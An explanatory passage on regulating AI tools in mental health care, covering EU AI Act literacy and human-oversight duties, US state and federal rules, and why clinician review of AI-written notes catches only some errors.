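The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls anyone who uses an AI system in their work a "deployer", whether a hospital or a therapist in private practice. The EU recently weakened Article 4 of the Act, which covers AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

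The change took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. The European Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty altogether, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the European Parliament refused. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the remaining duty an "obligation of means", so an employer has to make an effort but doesn't have to show that it worked. Article 4 doesn't require a test, but the measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the tool and whom they will use it on, so a generic webinar about office software would be a poor fit for a crisis service.

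Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, and decide to disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

These duties don't apply yet. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A program that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for essential services would probably fall under the first date, and diagnostic software that counts as a medical device may fall under the second. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be high-risk. The Commission has until 2 August 2027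 to specify where equivalent product laws can replace some requirements, and it may limit Article 14 in this way.

In the US, the first rules on AI in mental health care have come from the states. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, conduct therapy with clients or detect their emotions. Professionals must review and approve any treatment plan AI produces, and they must get clients' written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care in 2025, while Utah set disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots.

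A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act addresses discrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools, including simple scoring sheets as well as AI. Health programmes that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. A clinic covered by the rule would therefore need to know if its suicide risk score uses age and, if so, consider whether the score treats older clients unfairly.

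That duty, in section 92.210, took effect on 1 May 2025. Courts have since struck down other parts of the same regulations, and a federal agency can revise the rest, so a clinic should check the section's current wording before relying on it.

### Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Illinois allows an AI-written treatment plan if a professional approves it, and the professional guidance also relies on someone checking the output. This protects clients only if she finds the errors. How many she finds depends on how much she reads and how well:

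share of errors caught = share of outputs read carefully × share of errors found in careful reading

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 100 notes, ten of which contain a serious error. A therapist signs all 100, but she reads only half of them carefully and skims the rest. She finds 70% of the errors in the notes she reads carefully and none in the notes she skims. Overall, she catches 35% of the errors, so six or seven bad notes enter the record with her signature.

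Telling her about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, is unlikely to close that gap. Lyell and colleagues warned their medical students about faulty alerts, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, yet the software's errors still misled both groups.

A human reviewer helps most when she has information the tool lacks and the ability to act on it. The call workers in Allegheny County had both, and they caught many scores that were too low. By contrast, a supervisor who signs off on 30 AI-written plans for clients she has never met can spot a plan that contradicts itself but has little chance of noticing what is missing.

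Another argument for keeping a human in charge is that clients deserve a person who will answer their questions and take responsibility for a decision. That is a good reason even if the reviewer catches no errors. But having someone to blame afterwards doesn't prevent the harm. If the law also protects the vendor, the company that could fix the fault for every clinic has less reason to do so, and the therapist takes the blame for a mistake she may have had no practical way to find.

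### What an employer has to supply besides a course

Checking AI-written notes takes up some of the time that AI saves. Suppose an AI scribe saves a counsellor five minutes on each of six notes a day, before any checking. If comparing each note with the transcript takes three minutes, she has 12 minutes left over. A manager who books another client into the full 30 minutes takes away the time she needs for checking. Employers should time the checking with real notes before they change anyone's caseload.

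Staff also need information that only the employer or vendor can get, including the tool's error rates for clients like theirs and any faults colleagues have reported. The clinic that knew its scribe left out remarks made late in a session could have told its counsellors in one sentence, and they would have known where to look. The contract should require the vendor to keep old versions of the tool's output, because otherwise nobody can establish later what the clinician saw.

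Authority means that a counsellor can act on her own judgement without being punished for it. If she needs a manager's permission to ring a client whom the software rates as low risk, she'll sometimes decide it isn't worth asking. A service can require a second opinion before someone lowers a high-stakes warning, but it should let staff take a cautious step, such as a phone call, straight away. It shouldn't set targets for how often staff agree with the tool. Somebody on duty must also be able to switch the tool off. If an AI scribe begins to add "denies suicidal thoughts" to notes when nobody asked the client about them, correcting the notes one at a time leaves every other clinician exposed to the same error.

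The employer also has to make it possible to work without the tool, because clients can withdraw their consent under the APS guidelines and the software will sometimes fail. If a therapist must then write her notes in her lunch break, she has a reason to hope that clients say yes, and they may notice. The clinic should give her the extra ten minutes she needs to write them.
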